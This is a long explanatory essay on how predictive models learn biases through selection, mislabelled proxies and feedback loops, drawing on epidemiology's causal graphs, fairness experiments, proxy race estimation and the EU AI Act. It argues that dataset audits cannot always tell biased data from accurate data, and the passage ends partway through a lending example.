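# Biases that models learn from selection, labels and feedback, and the limits of dataset audits

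## Causal graphs, kinds of bias and what a model learns

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for making predictions from recorded examples instead of getting it from a programmer. A bank's model can learn from the files of past borrowers which features of an application went with repayment, and a hospital's model can learn from old patient records which signs came before a diagnosis. The rule can be systematically wrong about some people, such as by being too pessimistic about applicants from one district or too slow to flag an illness in women. A learned bias is a gap between what a model learns from its data and the truth about the people or cases to which its owners will apply it, when that gap differs between groups or kinds of case. Those people or cases are the population of use.

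A careful look at training data would clearly reveal some of the biases that models acquire. In June 2020 an observer gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a system from Duke University that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and it produced an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and pointed to the training photographs, most of which showed white people. Timnit Gebru, who co-led AI ethics at Google, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange, LeCun then said he had never meant that data were the only cause, and listed a model's features, architecture, objective and deployment as other causes.

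The imbalance in PULSE's photograph collection was easy to find by counting. VentureBeat reported that an analysis of part of the collection found far more white women and men than Black women. Other biases can't be found this way. Shenson, Sheares and Fearce (2025), in *What Should Health Professions Students Learn About Data Bias?*, warn medical students that examining the numbers alone cannot show whether they are accurate, because "data bias emerges from a process". A table can be free of typing errors and evenly balanced between groups, and still mislead because of who was included or what the clerk actually recorded. Epidemiologists have long worked on this problem, and their approach applies to machine learning with some changes.

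### Confounders and colliders

Epidemiologists study who falls ill and why, often without experiments, since they can't, for example, assign people at random to smoke. They therefore need to tell whether a pattern in their records reflects a cause or has some other origin. One of their tools is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins define the arrows precisely. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that smoking directly affects lung cancer in at least one person. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim, because it means that smoking has no direct effect on lung cancer in anyone. The arrows never form a loop, and the graph must include every common cause of any two variables in it, even if nobody measured that cause. Investigators draw the arrows mostly from what they already know about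 the subject or are willing to assume.

On this account, two variables can be associated in a dataset for three structural reasons: one causes the other, they share a cause, or they share an effect and the investigator looks only at cases with a particular value of that effect. Variables can also be associated by chance. Collecting more data makes chance associations fade but does not remove structural ones.

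Hernán and Robins illustrate a shared cause with cigarette lighters. People who carry a lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes lung cancer. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables go together although neither causes the other. Among nonsmokers, carrying a lighter no longer helps to predict cancer.

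The strength of the association a confounder creates depends on both of its arrows. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) derives formulas for simple cases. When all the relations are linear and each variable is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the non-causal part of the association is the product of the two arrows' strengths. For example, if a one-unit rise in the confounder raises each of two other variables by half a unit, a one-unit rise in one of them will appear to raise the other by a quarter of a unit, on top of any real effect.

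A collider is a common effect of two variables. It doesn't create an association between them by itself, but looking only at cases where the collider has a particular value can. This is less intuitive than confounding, so a numerical example helps. The example uses an imaginary town of 1,000 people and two diseases, A and B.

| | Has B | Does not have B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
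| Does not have A | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The diseases are independent, so B is as common among people with A as among people without it. Suppose the local hospital admits everyone who has A, B or both, and nobody else, and a researcher studies its 190 patients. Among the patients with A, 10% have B, as in the town. All the patients without A have B, since they would not otherwise be in hospital. In the hospital's records, A therefore appears to protect strongly against B. Every record is accurate, so checking them against the patients would not reveal the bias.

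The effect remains when the example is made less extreme. Suppose the hospital also admits a tenth of the people with neither disease, for reasons such as broken legs. That adds 81 patients, and the share with B among patients without A falls from 100% to 53% (90 of 171), still far above the town's 10%. If people are admitted mostly because they have both diseases at once, A and B will instead look positively linked among the patients.

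Selecting on a consequence of the collider causes the same bias. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and doctors prescribe a diuretic to people with heart disease. Among people who take the diuretic, the gene variant and smoking will be associated, even if they are unrelated in the whole population. Investigators who study only these people may not realize they are selecting on heart disease.

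### The three kinds of bias in epidemiology

Epidemiologists sort the systematic errors in their studies into confounding, selection bias and measurement bias. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still bases its procedure on this classification. By the textbook's definition, an error is systematic if even an infinite amount of data would not determine the size of the causal effect.

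Confounding bias occurs when treatment and outcome share a cause that the analysis does not account for. Physically fit people are more likely to be active firefighters and more likely to live long, so a comparison of death rates makes firefighting look safer than it is. If the investigators measured fitness well, they can compare firefighters with equally fit people in other jobs.

The term "selection bias" used to cover a mix of problems, including volunteers who differ from people who decline, patients who drop out, and badly chosen comparison groups. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) argued that these problems share one causal structure: the analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables, one being the treatment or a cause of it, and the other the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Conditioning on a variable means looking within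 one value of it, as the researcher did by studying only the hospital's patients. That case is called Berkson's bias, and Hernán and colleagues fit it into the same scheme.

Their example of patients who leave a study shows how the bias can enter a randomised trial. In a trial of an HIV drug that does nothing to prevent AIDS, some patients leave because of the drug's side effects and others because they are too ill to attend. A treated patient who stays despite side effects therefore tends to be less ill than an untreated patient who stays. Among those who remain, the drug appears to prevent AIDS. Randomisation does not prevent this bias, because patients drop out after they are randomised.

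The boundaries between these kinds of bias are not always clear. Wijesuriya and colleagues count collider bias as one type of selection bias and add a second, which can occur without a collider, in which the sample differs from the target population in something that alters the size of the effect. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to common mistakes with such graphs, notes that some writers classify certain structures as confounding while others classify them as selection.

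Measurement bias arises when the recorded value differs from the true one. Random data-entry errors tend to weaken an association. Errors in one variable that depend on the true value of the other are worse, because they can strengthen an association as easily as weaken it. For example, physicians who suspect that a drug harms the liver will monitor patients taking it more closely, and so will record more liver damage among them, whether or not the drug causes any. Measurement bias has no single shape on a causal graph, so one draws the true and recorded variables as separate points and looks for anything besides the true variable that has an arrow into the recorded one.

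### Carrying the scheme over to prediction

Most of this literature concerns the effect of a treatment. A predictive model has a different task, and the notation has to change with it. Write

- x for the inputs, meaning everything about a case that goes into the model;
- L for the recorded label, the thing developers train the model to predict;
- Y for the outcome that matters to the user;
- S = 1 for cases that are in the labelled data.

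L and Y are often different. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal graph for prediction that separates them, with examples such as re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending and the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. The indicator S comes from the literature on selection. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) use it for whether a patient in the United States attended the one hospital that supplied the data. Their motivating case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three healthcare systems and then used in hospitals across the country. Critics later faulted it for generalising poorly.

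Given enough data, a model flexible enough to fit any pattern will learn P(L=1 | x, S=1). In words, this is the share of positive labels among the cases in the labelled data that have inputs x. The user wants P(Y=1 | x), the share of people with inputs x in the population of use for whom the outcome really occurs. The gap between these two quantities splits into a label part and a selection part:

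**Label part:** P(L=1 | x, S=1) − P(Y=1 | x, S=1)

**Selection part:** P(Y=1 | x, S=1) − P(Y=1 | x)

The two lines add up to the whole gap because P(Y=1 | x, S=1), the true rate among the cases in the data, is subtracted in one line and added in the other. This requires no assumption about how the data arose. The label part comes from errors in the labels of the people in the data, and the selection part comes from differences between those people and others with the same inputs.

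Someone could train a model on the hospital's 190 patients to predict B from whether a person has A. The diagnoses are correct, so the label part is zero. For people with A, the selection part is also zero, since 10% of them have B in both the hospital and the town. For people without A, the selection part is 90 percentage points, since 100% of them have B in the hospital but only 10% do in the town. If the developers tested the model on held-out patients, it would make no mistakes about people without A. In the town, it would predict B for all 900 people without A, and 810 of them would not have it.

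Suppose 20% of people in each of two districts have some illness. Doctors detect and record 90% of cases in the first district and 60% in the second, and neither district records any false cases. A model that has the district among its inputs learns rates of 18% and 12%, so the label part of the bias is −2 points in the first district and −8 in the second. Using the model to allocate help will direct it away from the district where doctors already miss more of the sick. The missed cases would matter less if doctors missed the same share everywhere. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) argues more generally that good performance on a proxy label does not guarantee accuracy on the true outcome when the error between them is not random.

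The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the second district's data came from a clinic whose patients are sicker than their neighbours with the same inputs, the selection part would be positive and might hide the undercount completely. Repairing only the labels would then make the model worse. Wijesuriya and colleagues similarly warn that correcting for one bias at a time in causal studies can mislead, because different biases may shift estimates in different directions.

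The rows of the dataset supply only one of the three probabilities in these expressions, P(L=1 | x, S=1). They lack the true outcomes of people in the data wherever L differs from Y, and they leave out everyone outside the data. Diligence alone therefore cannot remove all the limits of a dataset audit, meaning any check that someone can compute from the recorded rows of one dataset, including training a model on part of it and testing on the rest. An audit can still catch many faults, and knowledge from elsewhere can fill in what is missing. Sometimes one can argue that a part is zero. The selection part, for instance, is zero if the chance of entering the data does not depend on the outcome among people with the same inputs. But that is a claim about how the data arose, and the rows alone generally cannot prove it.

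Several familiar problems can be written with the same two expressions. Selective labels arise, for example, when a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to; here S = 1 means the applicant was approved. In a feedback loop, both expressions depend on earlier models, because a deployed model's decisions help determine who enters the next dataset and what officials record about them.

### What differs between a study and a model

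In epidemiology, bias is an error about a causal effect. Wijesuriya and colleagues define it as the difference between the expected value of the estimate and the effect's true value. A learned bias is instead an error about a rate among people with given inputs, so confounding plays a different role. *Writing a discussion section*, a guide for health researchers, calls confounding irrelevant to someone interested only in association. *Causal Inference* also says that associations due to common causes are "quite real". Smoking, for example, makes people more likely both to carry lighters and to get cancer. An insurer that charged higher premiums to people who carry lighters would be predicting cancer correctly, and would go wrong only if it tried to prevent cancer by taking the lighters away.

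That holds while conditions stay the same. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 smoke, and their risk of lung cancer is 10%, against 1% for everyone else. If 160 of the smokers and 40 of the nonsmokers carry lighters, the risk among carriers is 8.2%, and a model trained on the town's records will learn that figure. The next year, a shop gives every resident a lighter. The risk among carriers is now 2.8%, but the model still predicts 8.2% for each of them. No one's health has changed, and last year's records contained no error. A model that used smoking itself as an input would still be accurate.

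In the formula, the population of use is now this year's town, and the labelled cases come from last year's. The failure therefore appears in the selection part, although an epidemiologist would trace it to a confounder. So the three epidemiological kinds of bias do not map one to one onto the formula's two parts. Measurement bias in the outcome corresponds fairly closely to the label part. The selection part includes collider bias, samples that differ from the target population, and confounded associations that no longer hold.

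Selective sampling that does no harm in a well-run causal study can still bias a predictive model. In a case-control study, investigators deliberately recruit people with a disease far more often than people without it, and compare how many in each group had some exposure. With properly chosen controls, they can still recover the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly exposure and disease are associated. But if half the people in the study have the disease, a model trained on the same data to predict it learns an average risk of one half, however rare the disease is outside the study. Correcting the model's predicted risks requires the disease's true frequency, which has to come from another source.

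Some epidemiologists have complained that machine learning neglects populations in this sense. *Co-evolution of epidemiology and artificial intelligence* criticises software that evens out a model's performance between groups within a dataset, arguing that this balancing is mechanical and gives up on inference about the population. The formula supports at least part of the complaint, because equal error rates measured against L among people with S = 1 are compatible with any pattern of errors measured against Y among everyone else.

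### Injustice that the data record correctly

Even if both parts are zero, it may be wrong to act on a model's predictions. The labels can be right, the people in the data can be like the people outside it, and the predictions can match the truth for every group. But past mistreatment can make one group poorer or sicker, and accurate records will contain the difference. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review of the medical literature, observes that historical bias may be present even when developers carry out every step optimally. Binkytė and colleagues use "bias" for an error of estimation and "discrimination" for unjust treatment.

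Shenson and colleagues describe how nineteenth-century investigators found a difference in lung capacity between Black people and white soldiers and attributed it to biology, although enslavement and harmful environments would account for it. Later equations for interpreting lung tests included a "race correction". If the original measurements were accurate, a model that predicted lung capacity from race would have shown no gap between prediction and measurement for that population. But using its predictions as the standard of health would treat the effects of injury as normal for the people injured. Shenson and colleagues write that such standards can affect the assessment of occupational lung disease and eligibility for transplants. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* holds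 that people should not receive less of what is due to them because of such an attribute, and that the accuracy of a forecast does not settle what is due.

All of this depends on the choice of Y. If Y is defined as the lung capacity a person would have had without the harmful exposure, the difference reappears as a large label part. Choosing Y is therefore partly a moral decision, which cannot be settled by the formula alone. That definition is hard to use in practice because nobody can record how a person would have fared under a different history, so an estimate of the gap would rest heavily on assumptions.

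In practice, injustice and error often occur together. Shenson and colleagues point out that major American health surveys leave out people in prison, and that the United States imprisons Black men disproportionately. Estimates of heart-disease risk among young Black men therefore rest on an unrepresentative sample, which is a selection problem in the epidemiological sense. Surveying prisoners as well would fix the sample, but even a perfect sample would not settle whether it is right to imprison so many Black men.

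## What dataset audits examine and what they find

Suppose a bank wants to check 50,000 past loan records before it trains a model on them. An auditor can begin by reading a few hundred, and may find incomes with an extra zero or a box that some branches never filled in. They can then count how many borrowers are women, how many live in each district and how many in each group repaid. They can also measure correlations between columns, and may find that a borrower's postcode strongly predicts their ethnicity. Finally, the auditor can train a model on most of the records, test it on the rest and compare its mistakes between groups. The model might wrongly reject 20% of the women who repaid but only 10% of the men who did.

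These checks are all worth doing because they catch different faults. Counts and correlations cover only the recorded columns, while a person reading the files may notice something nobody thought to record. A trained model can pick up combinations of columns that no reader would spot. But the auditor judges the model's predictions against the recorded labels, so if a clerk wrote down the wrong outcome, a prediction that repeats the error counts as correct.

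Another kind of evidence is documentation, an account of how the rows came about, usually written by the people who made the dataset. It covers where they got the records, whom they left out, and who assigned the labels under what instructions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet answering such questions. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, observe that most of the prominent schemes for documenting data are qualitative. A single line about whom the imaginary hospital admits would have exposed the bias in its 190 records. But documentation depends on its writers' knowledge and honesty, and often can't be checked against the rows.

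### Faults that people found by looking

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted labels for fourteen conditions from radiologists' written reports. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, looked through the images labelled as collapsed lung and saw that many showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model could therefore score well by detecting the tube, but it would be least useful for patients who had not yet been treated. Later tests confirmed that models did worse on images without a drain. Comparing errors between men and women would not have revealed this, because someone had to notice the drains before anyone could count them.

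John Zech and colleagues described a related fault in 2018. They had pooled chest X-rays from several hospital systems to train a neural network to detect pneumonia. They found that a network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, partly from the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the others', so identifying the system helped predict the diagnosis. A simple table of diagnoses by hospital would have revealed this risk.

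Some problems can be found just by reading a dataset's list of categories. Researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for more than a decade. Its makers had taken the category names automatically from a large database of English nouns. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the categories included racist and misogynistic slurs, with photographs of people filed under them, and MIT withdrew the collection.

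### Damaging datasets on purpose

Individual cases like these can't establish which kinds of fault do most to make a model unfair. Ceccon and colleagues investigated this by damaging datasets deliberately and measuring the effect. They used seven that are popular in fairness research:

- Adult, from the 1994 US census, for predicting income;
- Compas, for predicting whether defendants will reoffend;
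- Crime, for predicting the crime rates of American communities;
- Folktables, a newer set of US census data, for predicting employment;
- German, for predicting whether borrowers will repay;
- the NIH chest X-rays;
- Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions.

They altered only the data used to build each model and left the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they changed some or all of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label is the one that tends to bring a benefit, such as a loan or medical attention. They repeated each run ten times.

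Their main measure was the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the model identifies as positive. The gap in the table below is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The last column shows how well a second model could predict a person's group from the other inputs, measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

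| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Gap, unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white group | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
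| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group altogether changed the gap little in most datasets. The largest increase was for women in the Adult data, and even there the gap had only reached 0.09 when the researchers removed 80% of the women. This is probably because the same inputs predicted the same outcome in both groups, so a model could learn the pattern from one group alone. Where the signs of an illness differ between groups, leaving one out should do more harm. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups to test models, since it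 often adds little to training.

Flipping labels did much more damage. On the NIH X-rays, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.48. Compas and Folktables were exceptions, with no statistically significant change even when the researchers flipped every positive label.

The last column of the table helps explain the exceptions. An X-ray shows clearly whether the patient is a woman, so a model can learn to diagnose women less often even if it isn't given the patient's sex. In Folktables the inputs are less predictive of race, and the model could not confine the error to non-white people. As the researchers flipped more labels, it also identified fewer of the white people who had jobs. The gap stayed small partly because the predictions got worse for everyone, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would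 miss. When the researchers removed the inputs that correlated most with the protected attribute in Adult and Folktables, flipped labels widened the gap less.

Ceccon and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that adding people with badly chosen labels can be worse than adding nobody. After they flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when they left the whole group out of training than when they kept it in. But in five of those six, the change was smaller than its standard deviation across the ten runs. In the sixth, for unmarried people in Adult, the gap fell by 0.13.

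The test data were also clean only in the sense that they were random samples of the original datasets. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the Compas test labels already contain that bias. The experiments add known damage to L in the training data, then measure errors against L in the test data. These match errors against Y only to the extent that the original labels were right.

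### Three measures for data without a clean test set

An auditor usually has one dataset, and any bias in it affects both the training and test portions. If the NIH labels had recorded every sick woman as healthy, a model that classified all women as healthy would appear to make no mistakes about them. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose three measures that don't need clean data.

Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of a dataset's rows minus the disadvantaged group's share. It is 0.78 for Folktables, where 89% of people are white, and 0.08 for the NIH X-rays, where 54% are men. Removing the disadvantaged group did not change the gap between the groups in Folktables but widened it on the X-rays, so a high value does not reliably indicate harm. Deciding whether a value is too high also requires knowing each group's share of the population where the model will be used,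 which the dataset doesn't include.

The second measure is how predictable the protected attribute is, as shown in the last column of the table. A high value means a model could easily learn a bias against one group if the labels contain that bias. It is not itself a fault, since men's and women's chests look different.

Separation difference is meant to detect biased labels. The auditor trains a model on the recorded labels and averages two comparisons:

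- the AUC among advantaged people minus the AUC among disadvantaged people;
- the chance that the model ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, minus the chance that it ranks a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative.

The assumption is that biased labels make the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives harder to tell apart, which raises the average. In the experiments, the average rose as the researchers flipped more labels, though barely on Compas.

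Those experiments flipped labels at random, so a person who lost a positive label looked just like one who kept it. Biased officials can be much more consistent. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) instead used an unfair but perfectly predictable rule, which gave white people a positive label if they scored at least 0.3 on some scale and Black people only if they scored at least 0.7.

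An example shows how this affects the separation difference. Suppose scores in two groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone who scores at least 0.5 truly qualifies. Officials label the advantaged group correctly but require 0.7 from the disadvantaged group, which denies the label to 40% of its qualified members. For comparison, suppose they instead deny it to a random 40% of those members. With ties counted as half, the separation difference in each case is as follows.

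| How the labels go wrong | Model can tell the groups apart | Model ranks people by score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random 40% of qualified people denied | 0.07 | 0 |
| Higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group | 0 | −0.03 |

When the model can tell the groups apart, it learns each group's cut-off exactly and sorts both groups perfectly by the recorded labels, so the separation difference detects no bias. When the model has only the score, the separation difference turns slightly negative, which would suggest a bias against the wrong group. In that case it misses even random denials, because the two comparisons cancel. A low separation difference is therefore weak evidence that the labels are fair. Other labels can be wrong just as predictably, including the cost of care when it is used as a proxy for medical need.

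An auditor who counted labels in this example would find that 50% of one group and only 30% of the other have positive labels, but would not know whether officials had applied a harsher rule or the groups really differed. Hinnefeld and Mammo met the same difficulty when they tested six fairness metrics on data about who would sign up for a state agency's services. In one experiment, they made the two groups alike by taking only white people and assigning race at random. All six metrics then indicated the least bias in the version with no added bias. In the other experiment, they kept the original data, in which 54% of white people and 12% of Black people had positive labels, and treated that difference as real. All six metrics indicated substantial bias before the researchers had added any, and most hardly changed when the researchers biased the labels. Ceccon and colleagues likewise concede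 that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Nearly all of these checks require the auditor to know each person's group. American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, including in a case against Ally Bank in 2013. For each race, the standard method multiplies two numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1:

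P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when, for example, relatives live near each other. A newer version also uses first names. Draft insurance rules in Colorado provide for such estimates.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the newer version on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file includes self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postal area. Of the voters the method classed as Black, 74% described themselves as Black and 22% as white. The method classed about a third of the self-described Black voters in the sample as white.

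Such errors distort a comparison of averages. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. The group classed as Black includes many white people and vice versa, and this mixing alone would shrink the measured gap to $1.71. But Xin and colleagues found a gap of $3.42 using guessed race. The errors were not random, because the method relies on where people live and premiums also vary by location. For example, a Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be classed as white, which can leave the group classed as Black concentrated in places with higher premiums.

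The direction of the error varied by group, so an auditor with only the guessed labels would not have known which way to correct. Guessed race understated the gap for Asian voters ($1.77 instead of $2.04) and Hispanic voters ($3.32 instead of $3.55). Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions brought both gaps within about 5% of the figures from self-reported race, but the gap for Black voters was still 31% too high.

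### What regulators ask for

European law now makes it easier to use real data on protected attributes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 by adding Article 4a. This article lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and lending. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. Article 4a already applies, unlike most of the rules for high-risk systems.

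Article 10 of the Act, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*), requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An audit can do part of that work. Providers must also attend to how they collected the data, where the data came from, and what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which are matters for documentation. The July amendment left these duties unchanged. The datasets must also be "sufficiently representative", which no one can judge without information about the people on whom the system will be used. The Act does not specify how to carry out the examination or how much evidence is enough. Ceccon and colleagues give this vagueness as a reason for developing their measures.

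The Act also covers feedback loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This requirement does not clearly cover a model that stays fixed for a year until its developers train a replacement on records it helped to create. Article 10 may cover this case, because it requires providers to look for bias especially where outputs influence later inputs.

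Under the amended Act, these duties on high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

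The American standards agency NIST has published voluntary guidance that covers much more than data. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) criticise efforts to deal with bias for concentrating on computational matters, such as whether datasets are representative. They also trace bias to institutions whose ordinary rules favour some groups and to errors of human judgement. Bias can enter when a team decides that a problem needs AI at all, or when an official misreads a model's output, and neither shows up in the training data. The drawback of this breadth is a long catalogue of biases, many of them hard to measure.

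Schwartz and colleagues warn that checking whether groups perform equally well can miss problems that affect one person. In one of their legal examples, a disabled applicant may do badly on a hiring test because of its format, although other disabled applicants do well. American disability law may require the employer to change the test for that one person. They add that removing the difference between groups would not necessarily help the applicant.

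## Why one dataset can come from a fair or an unfair process

A short argument supports the concession by Ceccon and colleagues that an auditor may be unable to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ:

1. An audit computes something from the recorded rows. If two processes would produce the same rows, every audit gives the same result for both.
2. Different causal processes can produce the same rows.
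3. A pattern that a model learns from those rows can be accurate if one process produced them and a bias if the other did.

If all three are true, no audit of that dataset alone can establish whether the model has learned a bias, even if the auditor has unlimited rows from the same source.

### Two towns with the same police records

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of police who stop people on the street and search them for drugs. Suppose one force's records look like this:

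| | Stops | Drugs found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Group b | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

Two very different towns could have produced these records. In the lottery town, the police stop a fifth of all residents, chosen at random. Half of group a carry drugs, compared with 14% of group b.

In the sign town, 14% of each group carry drugs. In each group, 20% show a visible sign associated with drug use, such as waiting on a particular corner. Half the people with the sign carry drugs, and only 5% of the others do. The police stop everyone in group b, but in group a they stop only people with the sign.

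| | People | Carry drugs | Stopped | Drugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery town, group a | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Lottery town, group b | 5,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Sign town, group a with the sign | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Sign town, group a without it | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign town, group b with the sign | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Sign town, group b without it | 800 | 40 | 800 | 40 |

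If officers write down only each person's group and whether they found drugs, the two towns' records are identical. A model trained on them will learn a rate of 50% for group a and 14% for group b. Both rates are correct in the lottery town, but in the sign town the rate for group a is 36 percentage points too high. The searches were accurate, so the label part of the bias is zero and the selection part accounts for the whole error. Testing the model on held-out stops would not reveal the error, because those stops have the same rates.

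The records can also mislead people about which group the police treat badly. In the sign town, officers stop 800 people in group b for no good reason, and 760 of them have no drugs. These fruitless searches make group b look more law-abiding than group a.

Loftus and colleagues draw the two possibilities as causal graphs. In one, an arrow runs from race to drugs, and neither affects whom the police stop. In the other, race and a hidden factor both affect whom the police stop, and the hidden factor also affects who carries drugs. Being stopped is then a collider, like hospital admission in the two-disease example. We can tell the graphs apart only if we know how the police work or run an experiment. In such an experiment, if officers picked 100 people in group a at random, they could expect to find drugs on about 50 of them in the lottery town and about 14 in the sign town.

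It would help only partly if officers had also recorded the sign in an extra column. The two towns' records could still match, because everyone in group a and a fifth of group b might show the sign in the lottery town. But a model that used the sign as an input would learn that half the people who show it carry drugs, which is true in both towns. The model would still have no examples of people in group a without the sign, so the overall rate in group a would remain unknown.

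### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A census would distinguish these two towns, because group b has 5,000 people in one and 1,000 in the other. But a theorem about missing data shows that there can be another town that even a census would not distinguish from the sign town.

Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if, among people with the same recorded data, the chance that an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome itself. In the sign town it does depend on the outcome, because the police are less likely to stop people in group a who have no drugs. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that every model with this kind of dependence has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the recorded data exactly as well.

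The proof rests on splitting a model in two. Write o for the recorded values, m for the missing ones and r for the pattern of what is missing. Then

P(o, m, r) = P(o, r) × P(m | o, r)

Only P(o, r) affects how well the model fits, because P(m | o, r) describes values that nobody saw, so P(m | o, r) can be replaced without changing the fit. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with the version in which, among people with the same recorded data, missing values have the same distribution as recorded ones.

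An auditor with a census of the sign town knows that the police never stopped 800 people in group a. In fact, 40 of them carry drugs. In the counterpart, these 800 people carry drugs at the same rate as the people whom the police did stop, so 400 of them carry drugs and the rate for the whole group is 50%. The counterpart is a town with 1,000 people in each group, where the police stop 200 people from group a by lot and everyone from group b. Its census and police records would match the sign town's.

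Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 people, taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. The government had decided to count anyone who stayed at home as a "no", so the relevant figure was the share of people who would both turn out and support independence. Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Treating all the missing answers as "no" gives 69%, and treating them all as "yes" gives 90%.

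The survey data could reject some explanations of the missing answers. The simplest model, in which not answering had nothing to do with a person's views, fitted poorly. But four other models reproduced the recorded answers perfectly and filled in the missing ones very differently. All four have the same missing-at-random counterpart, which puts the share at 89.2%. The plebiscite result was 88.5%, while an earlier model without the missing-at-random assumption had given 78.2%. This is some reason to start from that assumption in similar surveys, but the evidence for it came from the vote rather than the survey data.

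### Accurate predictions that people judge differently

In the sign town, the model's figure is wrong. A model's predictions can also be right under both processes, even though most people would find them acceptable under only one. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives such a case, which can be retold as a story about a lender that wants to predict who will repay.

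The two groups are equally large, with G = 1 for one and G = −1 for the other. Y is 1 for applicants who repay and −1 for those who don't. In the first process, 88% of the group with G = 1 repay, compared with 12% of the other group. Each applicant has a financial record, R, which equals Y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best score for predicting repayment is R + G, which adds a point for applicants in the first group and subtracts a point for those in the second.

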